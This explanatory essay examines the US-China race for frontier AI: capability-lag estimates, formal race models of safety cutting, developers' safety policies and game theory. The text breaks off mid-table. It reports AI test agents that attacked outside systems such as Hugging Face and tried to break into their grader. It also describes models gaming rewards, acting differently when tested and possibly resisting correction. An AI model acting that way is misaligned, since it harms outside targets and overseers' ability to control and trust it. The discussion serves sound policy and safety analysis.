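# The US-China Race for Advanced AI and Whether Economic Pressure Can Manage It

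## What the two countries are competing over

Companies in the United States and China are far ahead of companies anywhere else in developing advanced artificial intelligence, and both governments regard this work as a source of national power. The two countries compete mainly over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, work through a physics problem, look for security flaws in a computer network or answer a customer's complaint, so an improvement in the model carries over to all of those uses. Building and running such models takes compute (chips, data centres and the electricity to power them).

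Much of the argument concerns models that nobody has built yet. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would greatly exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. In a 2023 survey, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts have shortened a good deal since, and many people now expect AGI within a decade. One route from AGI to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next, stronger generation of AI. This can be partial or full. AI coding agents already do an important part of the engineering at AI companies, but self-improvement would be full only when no human needed to take part.

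### Why a lead might be decisive

The case that an eight-month lead could settle the balance of power in AI rests on recursive self-improvement. A common measure of AI progress is the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) estimates that this length doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country eight months ahead has models that handle tasks four times as long. If AI took over enough of the research to cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would cover eight doublings, and the tasks would be 256 times as long. This calculation assumes a speed-up that may not happen, and it leaves out whatever the trailing country can copy, steal or buy.

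Military analysts worry about what a country could do with such a lead. Rendall and colleagues list several possibilities. AI might locate an adversary's missile submarines and mobile launchers, or make an impenetrable missile defence possible, and either would cancel the nuclear deterrent that each country relies on. It might also help an attacker invent biological weapons faster than defenders can counter them. A lead so large that its holder could dominate everyone else is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that a Chinese lead would enable China to dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

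Others doubt most of this. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could protect their deterrents with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to beat, and some analysts expect espionage to erode any lead before its holder can use it. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies to Amodei that it matters what the lead is in. A drone force needs minerals, factories, energy and trained units as well as a good model, and one country could lead in models while the other leads in robots and manufacturing. This objection is strong for manufactured goods but weaker for cyberattacks, where a better model can do damage without a factory. Bauschard himself treats a cyber capability that a rival cannot counter as a serious advantage.

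Governments may act on the fear even if the sceptics are right. Rendall and colleagues point out that an unjustified worry about a first strike can make a state quick to attack in a crisis.

### The developers, and how far apart they are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead American AI development, and Meta and SpaceX AI are spending heavily to catch up. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) highlights the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi) and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu (GLM). Most of the Chinese developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The top American models are mostly closed, and customers pay for access.

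After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the size of the American lead was publicly disputed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding, which produces the parts of a website that visitors see. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concluded that China had caught up and that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, summarised in State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, had already described the performance gap as effectively closed. Government testers found that the gap had not closed, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in method.

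To express a gap in months, testers give American and Chinese models the same benchmarks (standard sets of problems), combine the scores into one number, and look up when an American model first reached the number that the best Chinese model has now. Combining the scores is the awkward step, because a point gained on an easy benchmark is worth less than a point on a hard one. The research group Epoch AI handles this with item response theory, a technique that treats a model like a pupil sitting exams of varying difficulty. Each model has an underlying capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which measures how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

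score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

so a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Fitting the equation to all the scores at once places every model on a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

According to Digital Today, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) made its own estimate for DeepSeek's V4 Pro using nine benchmarks in five areas, and put it level with OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested only hacking skills, with results reported in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders. After K3 was announced, scaling01 computed a preliminary Epoch-style score for it and compared the score with a more popular index from the firm Artificial Analysis.

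| Source | Chinese models | Yardstick | Lag behind the US frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models from 2023 to late 2025 | General capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks in five areas | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, in Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 narrow cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | General capability, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months; 6.1 on the fitted trend |
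| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months; 2.9 on the fitted trend |

The last two rows describe the same model, Kimi K3. Agent work and short coding problems, which K3 does best, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 scored below an OpenAI model seven months older. The gap in hacking was wider. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The strongest American models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and K3 in none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack once in ten tries.

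Some news reports give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6 percent for June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent in October. These percentages cannot be converted into a time lag, because most benchmark scores have a maximum of 100 and the last few points can take longer to gain than the thirty before them.

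All the figures in the table also look backward, showing how long ago the American frontier was where China is now. To judge how long a lead will last, a government needs the forward-looking gap, the time until China reaches today's American frontier, which scaling01 estimates is longer. On the national trend, Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its launch. On the steeper trends of Moonshot and Z.ai alone, they would match it at the end of December 2026, a little under nine months after launch. The difference matters for safety policy because Amodei's case for pacing, deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, holds that American companies can slow down only by the length of their lead.

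The best-supported estimate is that Chinese models lagged American ones in general ability by four to eight months in mid-2026. This is probably somewhat out of date, because OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra. It also covers only published models, and developers may be holding back stronger ones. The late-November forecasts suggest a wider gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecasts a lag of up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays a CNBC report that the gap could widen through 2027. In the same article, the Chinese industry analyst Xiang Ligang accepted that the gap "could persist for quite some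 time".

### What each side is trying to do

The American government's stated aim is to win. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that the Trump administration put "Winning the Race" on the cover of its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The year before, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme to reach AGI first, modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump's own version is "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is much less clear what winning would mean. The action plan's goal of technological supremacy has no defined endpoint, and an American company reaching AGI first would decide the race only if the decisive-lead argument is right.

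Planned spending reflects the same emphasis. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a House committee published by the Brookings Institution, puts planned spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion for 2026 alone. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years. Chan told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the competition were only about compute and a race to AGI.

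Chan's main point, however, is that Chinese policymakers are running "several different AI races". The first is for efficiency. Chinese developers favour designs that switch on only part of the model for each word it processes, and they store the model's numbers in less precise formats, so that the same chips do more work. The second is for adoption. Because Chinese models are free to download, developers worldwide build on them. They have overtaken American models in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer-service agent relies heavily on Qwen. Tao cites an official estimate that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI by the end of June 2026. The third race is to put AI in physical machines, where China's factories give it an advantage. The company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics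 is a target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. The fourth is for self-sufficiency in chips, which Chan compares to a Manhattan Project of its own.

This strategy is partly forced on China, because its developers cannot buy the best chips freely and have far less capital than their American rivals. Alvin Graylin, a technology entrepreneur, told DW that American chip curbs had forced Chinese labs to be "more creative and efficient". It is unclear what Beijing would do with ample compute. If its leaders actually prefer efficiency and adoption, China may not need much persuading to hold back at the frontier. If they favour them only because they lack the chips and capital to race, their restraint will last only as long as the shortage. Chan thinks both policy and constraint are at work, and nobody outside the Chinese leadership can say how much each contributes.

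Chan names DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese companies that talk of achieving AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a roadmap to superintelligence in September 2025. The clearest evidence of official views shows fear of advanced AI. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's journal of theory, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models were already showing signs of slipping out of human control, and that an intelligence explosion, a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, might endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who follows Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knew of no stronger language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. An essay in a party journal does not commit the government to anything, but it weakens the claim that Beijing regards superintelligence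 as an American fantasy.

### Whether it is an arms race

The phrase "AI race" covers several things. In an arms race, rivals build up military capability mainly in response to each other. In a technology race, they compete to develop and adopt a technology first, whatever its uses. In a commercial race, companies compete for customers, investors and staff. A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes for its own safety make another less safe and provoke a response. It can push two states into an arms race that neither wanted.

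The US-China competition over AI does not meet the strict definition of an arms race. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, uses the defence analyst Paul Scharre's test, which is abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries. British and German spending on warships before 1914 meets this test, as does American and Soviet spending in the Cold War, but rough estimates suggest that spending on military AI falls well short. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons and found that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. Many of them prefer "technology race". They accept, however, that an arms race in military uses of AI could form within the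 larger contest.

Private companies also build most advanced AI, and the American ones are racing one another. Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol a month later, a week before Kimi K3 appeared. Even without Chinese competitors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still compete with each other. A deal between Washington and Beijing would slow development only if each government could also restrain its own companies.

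Kot nevertheless defends the phrase as a metaphor for competition driven by fear of falling behind. Critics reply that AI research is international, with people and ideas constantly crossing borders. Kot answers that governments control how freely they cross and have recently been restricting it. The strongest part of the thesis concerns the security dilemma. An observer can count missiles and knows what they are for, but a data centre training a model for drug discovery looks the same from outside as one training a model for cyberattacks. Kot adds that the observer also judges the country. The more closely its companies answer to the state and its civilian industry works with the armed forces, the harder it is to believe that a civilian project will stay civilian. American officials have come to see China this way, and since 2022 they have moved from blocking sales to particular military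 users towards limits on the whole country. They described the controls as narrow security measures, while some outside analysts saw an attempt to stop China's economic rise. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes the pattern since then as a snowball effect, in which American controls lead China to seek leverage of its own.

A second group of critics thinks the race began as a story. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, in an essay that Rendall and colleagues quote, concludes that the picture of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". *When the chips are down* (April 2026), which he later wrote with three co-authors, examines the part that technology companies played. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* is based on it. The investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, argued against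 AI safety regulation by saying that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". *AI Arms Race 2.0*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government patronage. The companies' interest in the story doesn't make it false, so their lobbying is better evidence of where the story came from than of whether China is racing.

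Rendall and colleagues offer more direct evidence on that question. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it means to beat the United States to superintelligence, and neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the early atomic bomb. They add that the US government repeatedly loosened its rules on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government in an all-out race. That last point is now somewhat weaker, because Tao reports that by late November 2026 shipments of those chips had halted and the Commerce Department had issued a new rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese users through data centres in third countries.

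Paul Triolo, a critic of the export controls, calls the race to AGI a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in *A Costly Illusion of Control* (The Cairo Review, 2025). Triolo argues that American policymakers restricted China's access to chips because they believed that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, and that the restrictions gave Beijing reason to believe the United States was seeking that advantage. Triolo also writes that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection to its military, but on Kot's account, American officials no longer feel able to accept such assurances. The two accounts disagree about who started the contest, but both describe each side as interpreting the other's precautions as threats. In Triolo's worst case, Beijing comes to believe that American companies are close to AGI, using chips made in Taiwan, and moves against the island when it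 otherwise would not have.

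## Why racing makes AI harder to build safely

Competition over AI could end in disaster even if neither country ever used AI against the other. The worry is that developers who fear falling behind will test less, release sooner and tolerate warning signs, until one of them builds a system it cannot control. The argument has four premises:

1. Safety work costs time, money or capability.
2. Whoever reaches very advanced AI first gains a great deal.
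3. Each competitor therefore trims its precautions to stay ahead or catch up.
4. A serious failure harms everyone, including the competitors that were careful.

Safety work takes measurable resources. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring, which requires about 20 percent more compute, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The size of the prize for winning the race is less certain, because it rests on the decisive-lead argument, but competitors need only believe in the prize to act on it. Even so, they may not cut precautions, because a disaster would hurt the careless developer too. How far a developer cuts them depends on how it weighs that danger against the prospect of losing.

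### How far competitors will go

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed ability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Its score is c − s, so any increase in safety slows the team by the same amount. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

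A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its hostility toward rivals. At e = 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team has a random ability between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, ability matters more than recklessness, because dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score.

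Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.4 and 1.0, both know this, and e is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.7, the weaker team could win by choosing just under 0.3. That gives it nearly a 30 percent chance of success, against a rival's victory that it values at nothing, so it would gamble. The leader can see this coming and cuts its own precautions until the gamble stops being worthwhile. In general, a team that trails by D compares s − D, its payoff from undercutting the leader, with (1 − e)s, its payoff from letting the leader win. The two are equal when

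s = D / e

up to the maximum of 1. Here the lead is 0.4, so the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. Against a rival with an ability of only 0.2, the leader could take full precautions.

If each team knows only its own ability, a team of ability c in a race of n teams chooses a safety level of c / (en − e + 1), again capped at 1. The leader in the example then chooses 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls to 30 percent. The leader chooses more safety because it cannot see that its rival is close behind, and a team this able is probably well ahead.

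Averaging over every possible pair or group of teams gives the overall risk. The table shows the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for five races, including the case in which teams do not know even their own ability. In 2013, they thought this case was close to reality because developers knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build.

| Race | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all abilities |
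|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Less hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Very little hostility (e = 0.1) | 0% | 10% | 5% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 1, skill matters more (µ = 4) | 0% | 8% | 23% |

More hostility between teams always raises the risk, and adding more teams usually does too. Knowing a rival's position also raises the risk when hostility is high, because close rivals then know they are close, but it lowers the risk when there is very little hostility.

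These percentages are not forecasts, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes that every team knows exactly how dangerous its own shortcuts are, but a real developer that underestimated the danger would take more of them. The highest values of e are also hard to defend. If the disaster is human extinction, e = 1 means that a government considers a rival's success as bad as the end of humanity. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason this way, as the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implied, and accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

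### Luck, secrecy and close races

In that model the team with the highest score always wins. Research is less predictable, and Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂ after paying for their precautions, the first wins with probability

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

where e is now the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 1, 77 percent when m is 6 and almost certain victory when m is 30. Decisiveness in this sense is about how reliably a small lead wins the race. It has nothing to do with how much the winner then gains.

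Across most of the range that Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, risk rises with m, the decisiveness of the race, because a state gains more by cutting corners when the smallest edge wins than when luck settles most of the outcome. They also narrow the earlier finding about information. When states can see each other's ability, those far apart compete less hard, while those close together cut safety drastically. The second effect dominates only in highly decisive races. In the example they plot, with hostility at 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous condition once m passes 6.

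The basic model counts only the winner's precautions, but two countries that both build and run powerful AI systems can both have accidents. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that risk grows as the loser's precautions matter more, because each state then bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit. When hostility is at its maximum and neither side knows its own ability, safety levels can fall by half.

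Emery-Xu and colleagues chose historical cases to illustrate their model, and these are suggestive at best. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was in a close race and revived a delayed satellite programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and set off no race. American officials believed Soviet boasts about long-range missiles and had built 40 by 1961, when the Soviet Union had 4. But a missile build-up mainly raises the risk of war, while the model is about accidents in development. The atomic bomb fits the model better. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb would work. The Manhattan Project pressed on to its first test even though some of its physicists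 still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, a fear that Edward Teller had raised early on and that calculations had shown to be improbable.

The US-China contest has some of the features of the dangerous case. Public benchmarks show each side roughly where the other stands, and the gap between them is months. Nobody knows how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes AI development fairly well as long as larger versions of today's models keep improving. If superintelligence requires a new idea, luck will matter more and cutting corners will help less.

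### Defeat, war and loss of control

An accident is one of several ways a race could go wrong. Rendall and colleagues see three dangers for a country that races: its rival may win, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI.

The simplest risk of racing is defeat, since at most one country can win and it may not be the United States. Rendall and colleagues add a version of Triolo's self-fulfilling prophecy, in which China starts racing because it believes a race is already under way.

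War could start in several ways. Faster military decisions might tempt a government to hand part of its nuclear command to AI. The Soviet "dead hand" system, built to automate launch decisions, is a precedent. Because AI is hard to count, both sides could also enter a crisis expecting to win, and one might already have suffered a cyberattack without knowing it. A state that saw its rival's AI improving explosively might attack before the shift in power was complete. Rendall and colleagues have doubts about this last scenario, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and each country would be attacking a nuclear power to stop work that looks harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and might do so again to prevent a decisive shift in power.

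The new danger is loss of control, which comes from the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. Developers train models partly by rewarding good results, and capable models often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Models can also frequently tell when they are being tested, and they sometimes behave differently during tests. Almost any goal is easier for an AI to reach if it has more resources and can't be switched off, so a superintelligence might resist correction even without any hostility towards people. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence that year, found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large threat to human survival or that it posed none.

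A race makes the alignment problem harder in ways that a model with a single safety level leaves out. It leaves less time for research, and it encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. It also gives more influence to the least careful developer. If any one project could cause a catastrophe, the caution of the others would not prevent it. A 2020 count found 72 projects aiming at artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

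### What developers have done under pressure

The safety policies of the leading American companies contain the clearest evidence that competition affects precautions. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause. The clause is part of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still described in May 2026 as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August.

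Anthropic went further in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, promising to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, the blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

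The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps the change. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, though it adds that this situation has not yet arisen. An appendix sets out when Anthropic would delay a model capable of automating AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until it at least matches them. It also reserves the right to pause in other circumstances.

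The commitment to delay while ahead closely resembles the formula s = D / e, in which a leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. A company founded on safety concerns now plans for the behaviour that Armstrong and colleagues derived. This does not show that their model is right, since people at Anthropic know this literature and may have drawn on it. Nor do these policies show whether any company has released a less safe AI model because of a rival. A report that seemed to offer such evidence is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says that the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

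### China as an argument against regulation

In Washington, opponents of AI regulation regularly cite China. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" to criticize their belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. His main legislative example is a bill that would have barred American states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the United States would lose to China without it. The House of Representatives passed the bill in May 2025, but it did not become law. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President Vance said that too much regulation of AI could "kill a transformative industry". A month later, in a submission to the government, OpenAI described a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

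Abiri argues that sacrificing oversight for speed would make sense only if three claims were true, and he rejects all three: that speed produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows developers down a lot, and that the lead is worth more to national security than the oversight.

He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months, although a percentage gap is a poor measure of how much time separates them. His better point is that any particular capability spreads within months, so a country that permanently drops its safeguards gets only a brief advantage. Someone who expects recursive self-improvement will answer that a lead of a few months at the right moment might be enough.

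To assess the burden of regulation, Abiri relies on environmental law, where studies generally find small effects on competitiveness. That comparison may hold for reporting and testing rules, but it is less convincing for a rule whose purpose is to delay a dangerous model. His last objection, and the hardest to answer, is that weaker oversight also makes American models easier for others to misuse, in cyberattacks or in work on biological weapons, and a lead over China offers no protection against that.

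### Chinese rivals and American ones

The AI companies' own policies suggest that China is not the main source of pressure on safety, and that a deal with Beijing would therefore leave much of that pressure in place. Anthropic refers to "competitors" and OpenAI to "another frontier AI developer", without distinguishing American rivals from Chinese ones, and the nearest rivals are American. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, blames commercial incentives for the race to the bottom.

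The formula shows how the two kinds of pressure combine. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same hostility, but they mention different levels as a possible refinement. The leader can then be only as safe as its lowest D / e across all rivals allows. Suppose an American company is 0.1 ahead of an American rival with little hostility (e = 0.25) and 0.4 ahead of a very hostile Chinese rival (e = 1). Each rival limits the company's safety level to 0.4. If China left the race, the company would be no more careful, because its American rival would be just as close. An agreement between only the American companies would also fail, because the Chinese rival would still limit the company's safety level to 0.4.

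China's larger effect may be on politics. A US law could solve the problem of a race among American companies by holding them all to the same rules, but fear of China is a leading argument against such a law. On this reading, most of the daily pressure comes from domestic competition, and the rivalry with China makes that pressure harder to relieve.

One episode also suggests that developers can resist the pressure to race. OpenAI slowed down a month after the alarm over Kimi K3 in July 2026. If the race were close, hostile and decisive, that alarm should have made American developers less careful.

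### Whether competition can reward caution

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite lesson from the danger of misalignment, arguing in 2024 that the United States should race hard to build a "healthy lead" and then use part of it to work on safety at the critical moment. The formula partly supports his argument, because a leader far enough ahead takes full precautions.

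Rendall and colleagues doubt that China would wait quietly while the United States built up a wide lead, or that an American government would use the lead to improve safety. A wide lead can also make the laggard more reckless, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), which models when states use technologies before they know how to make them safe, found that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival holds off unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues, summarising an earlier version of that work, report that a larger gap lowers risk when hostility is low but raises it when hostility is high. Another difficulty is that companies decide whether to delay a model, and although the United States may be several months ahead of China, no American company is that far ahead of all its American competitors.

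Another reply is that the first premise doesn't always hold. Safety can help a product sell, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. Where it does, a company need not give up speed for safety as Armstrong and colleagues assume. But customers pay for reliability they can see, and they have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would mostly hurt other people, or for monitoring inside a developer's own research systems.

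*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes the fullest case that competition can improve safety. It describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and market forces push others to copy it. Amodei's main example is hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media.

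Part of this has outside support. GovAI notes that company safety frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so a voluntary practice can end up binding rivals that never chose it. The hiring evidence is weaker because it comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story. The mechanism also depends on companies competing for the same staff and customers, so it is weaker between companies in San Francisco and Hangzhou. Amodei concedes that the approach works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. By September 2026 he no longer thought the approach was enough.

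### The OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

One reason Amodei gives is the attack by OpenAI's agents. During a test, a large group of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including the model-sharing site Hugging Face. By his account, the agents behaved like a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and they tried to break into the system that graded their work. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal.

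The incident was an actual loss of control with a victim, rather than a forecast, but it does not prove that racing causes such failures. Amodei reports similar but less serious failures across the industry, including at Anthropic, and a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistakes. He estimates that within six to twelve months, an equally misaligned but more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He previously saw little sense in slowing down because, he writes, researchers could not have learned much about controlling strong models from the weak ones they had in 2023. He now thinks that a year or two of extra time would greatly reduce the danger, and he has proposed a three-step plan for pacing.

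OpenAI reacted sooner. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, cited the incident and early signs that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that the company was slowing both development and release. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that level and set out the stronger safeguards its release would need. The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and hoped for a slowdown, while the company reported that its agents were doing three days' work for every day its human researchers did (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*).

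Since then the leaders of both companies have talked less about what one careful developer should do and more about rules that would bind all developers. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for international standards in September. The company later proposed requiring every developer to show that its safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org. OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage and argued that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. Shared rules would also suit the companies already in front, and Amodei openly presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage or the American lead. The Chinese government would have reason to ask what it gains from a slowdown that preserves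 that lead.

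## Whether the two countries are locked into racing

Many people who accept that racing is dangerous still think the two countries cannot stop, because they believe each government does better by racing whether or not the other slows down. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a safety treaty would be extremely unstable even between governments that took the danger seriously, because breaking out of it would be easy and the prize enormous. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay posted by a philosophy teacher in August 2026, quotes and disputes that argument. If Aschenbrenner is right, promises and goodwill cannot produce a mutual slowdown, and only changing the incentives to race could. If he is wrong, each government might slow down once it believed the other would.

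### Three games

Game theorists study such choices by writing down what each side gets from every combination of actions. In the tables below, Washington and Beijing each decide whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. The first number in each cell is Washington's payoff and the second is Beijing's.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects whom the police question separately, each of whom gains by betraying the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, use these numbers to represent the view that they go on to attack:

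| | Beijing pauses | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Washington races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Washington does better by racing whatever Beijing does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Beijing pauses, and 2 instead of 0 if Beijing races. Beijing faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. Promising to pause would not change this outcome, because each side would break its promise even if it were certain that the other would keep its own.

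A trust problem, which game theorists call a stag hunt, differs in one respect. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, use payoffs of this kind for superintelligence:

| | Beijing pauses | Beijing races |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington pauses** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
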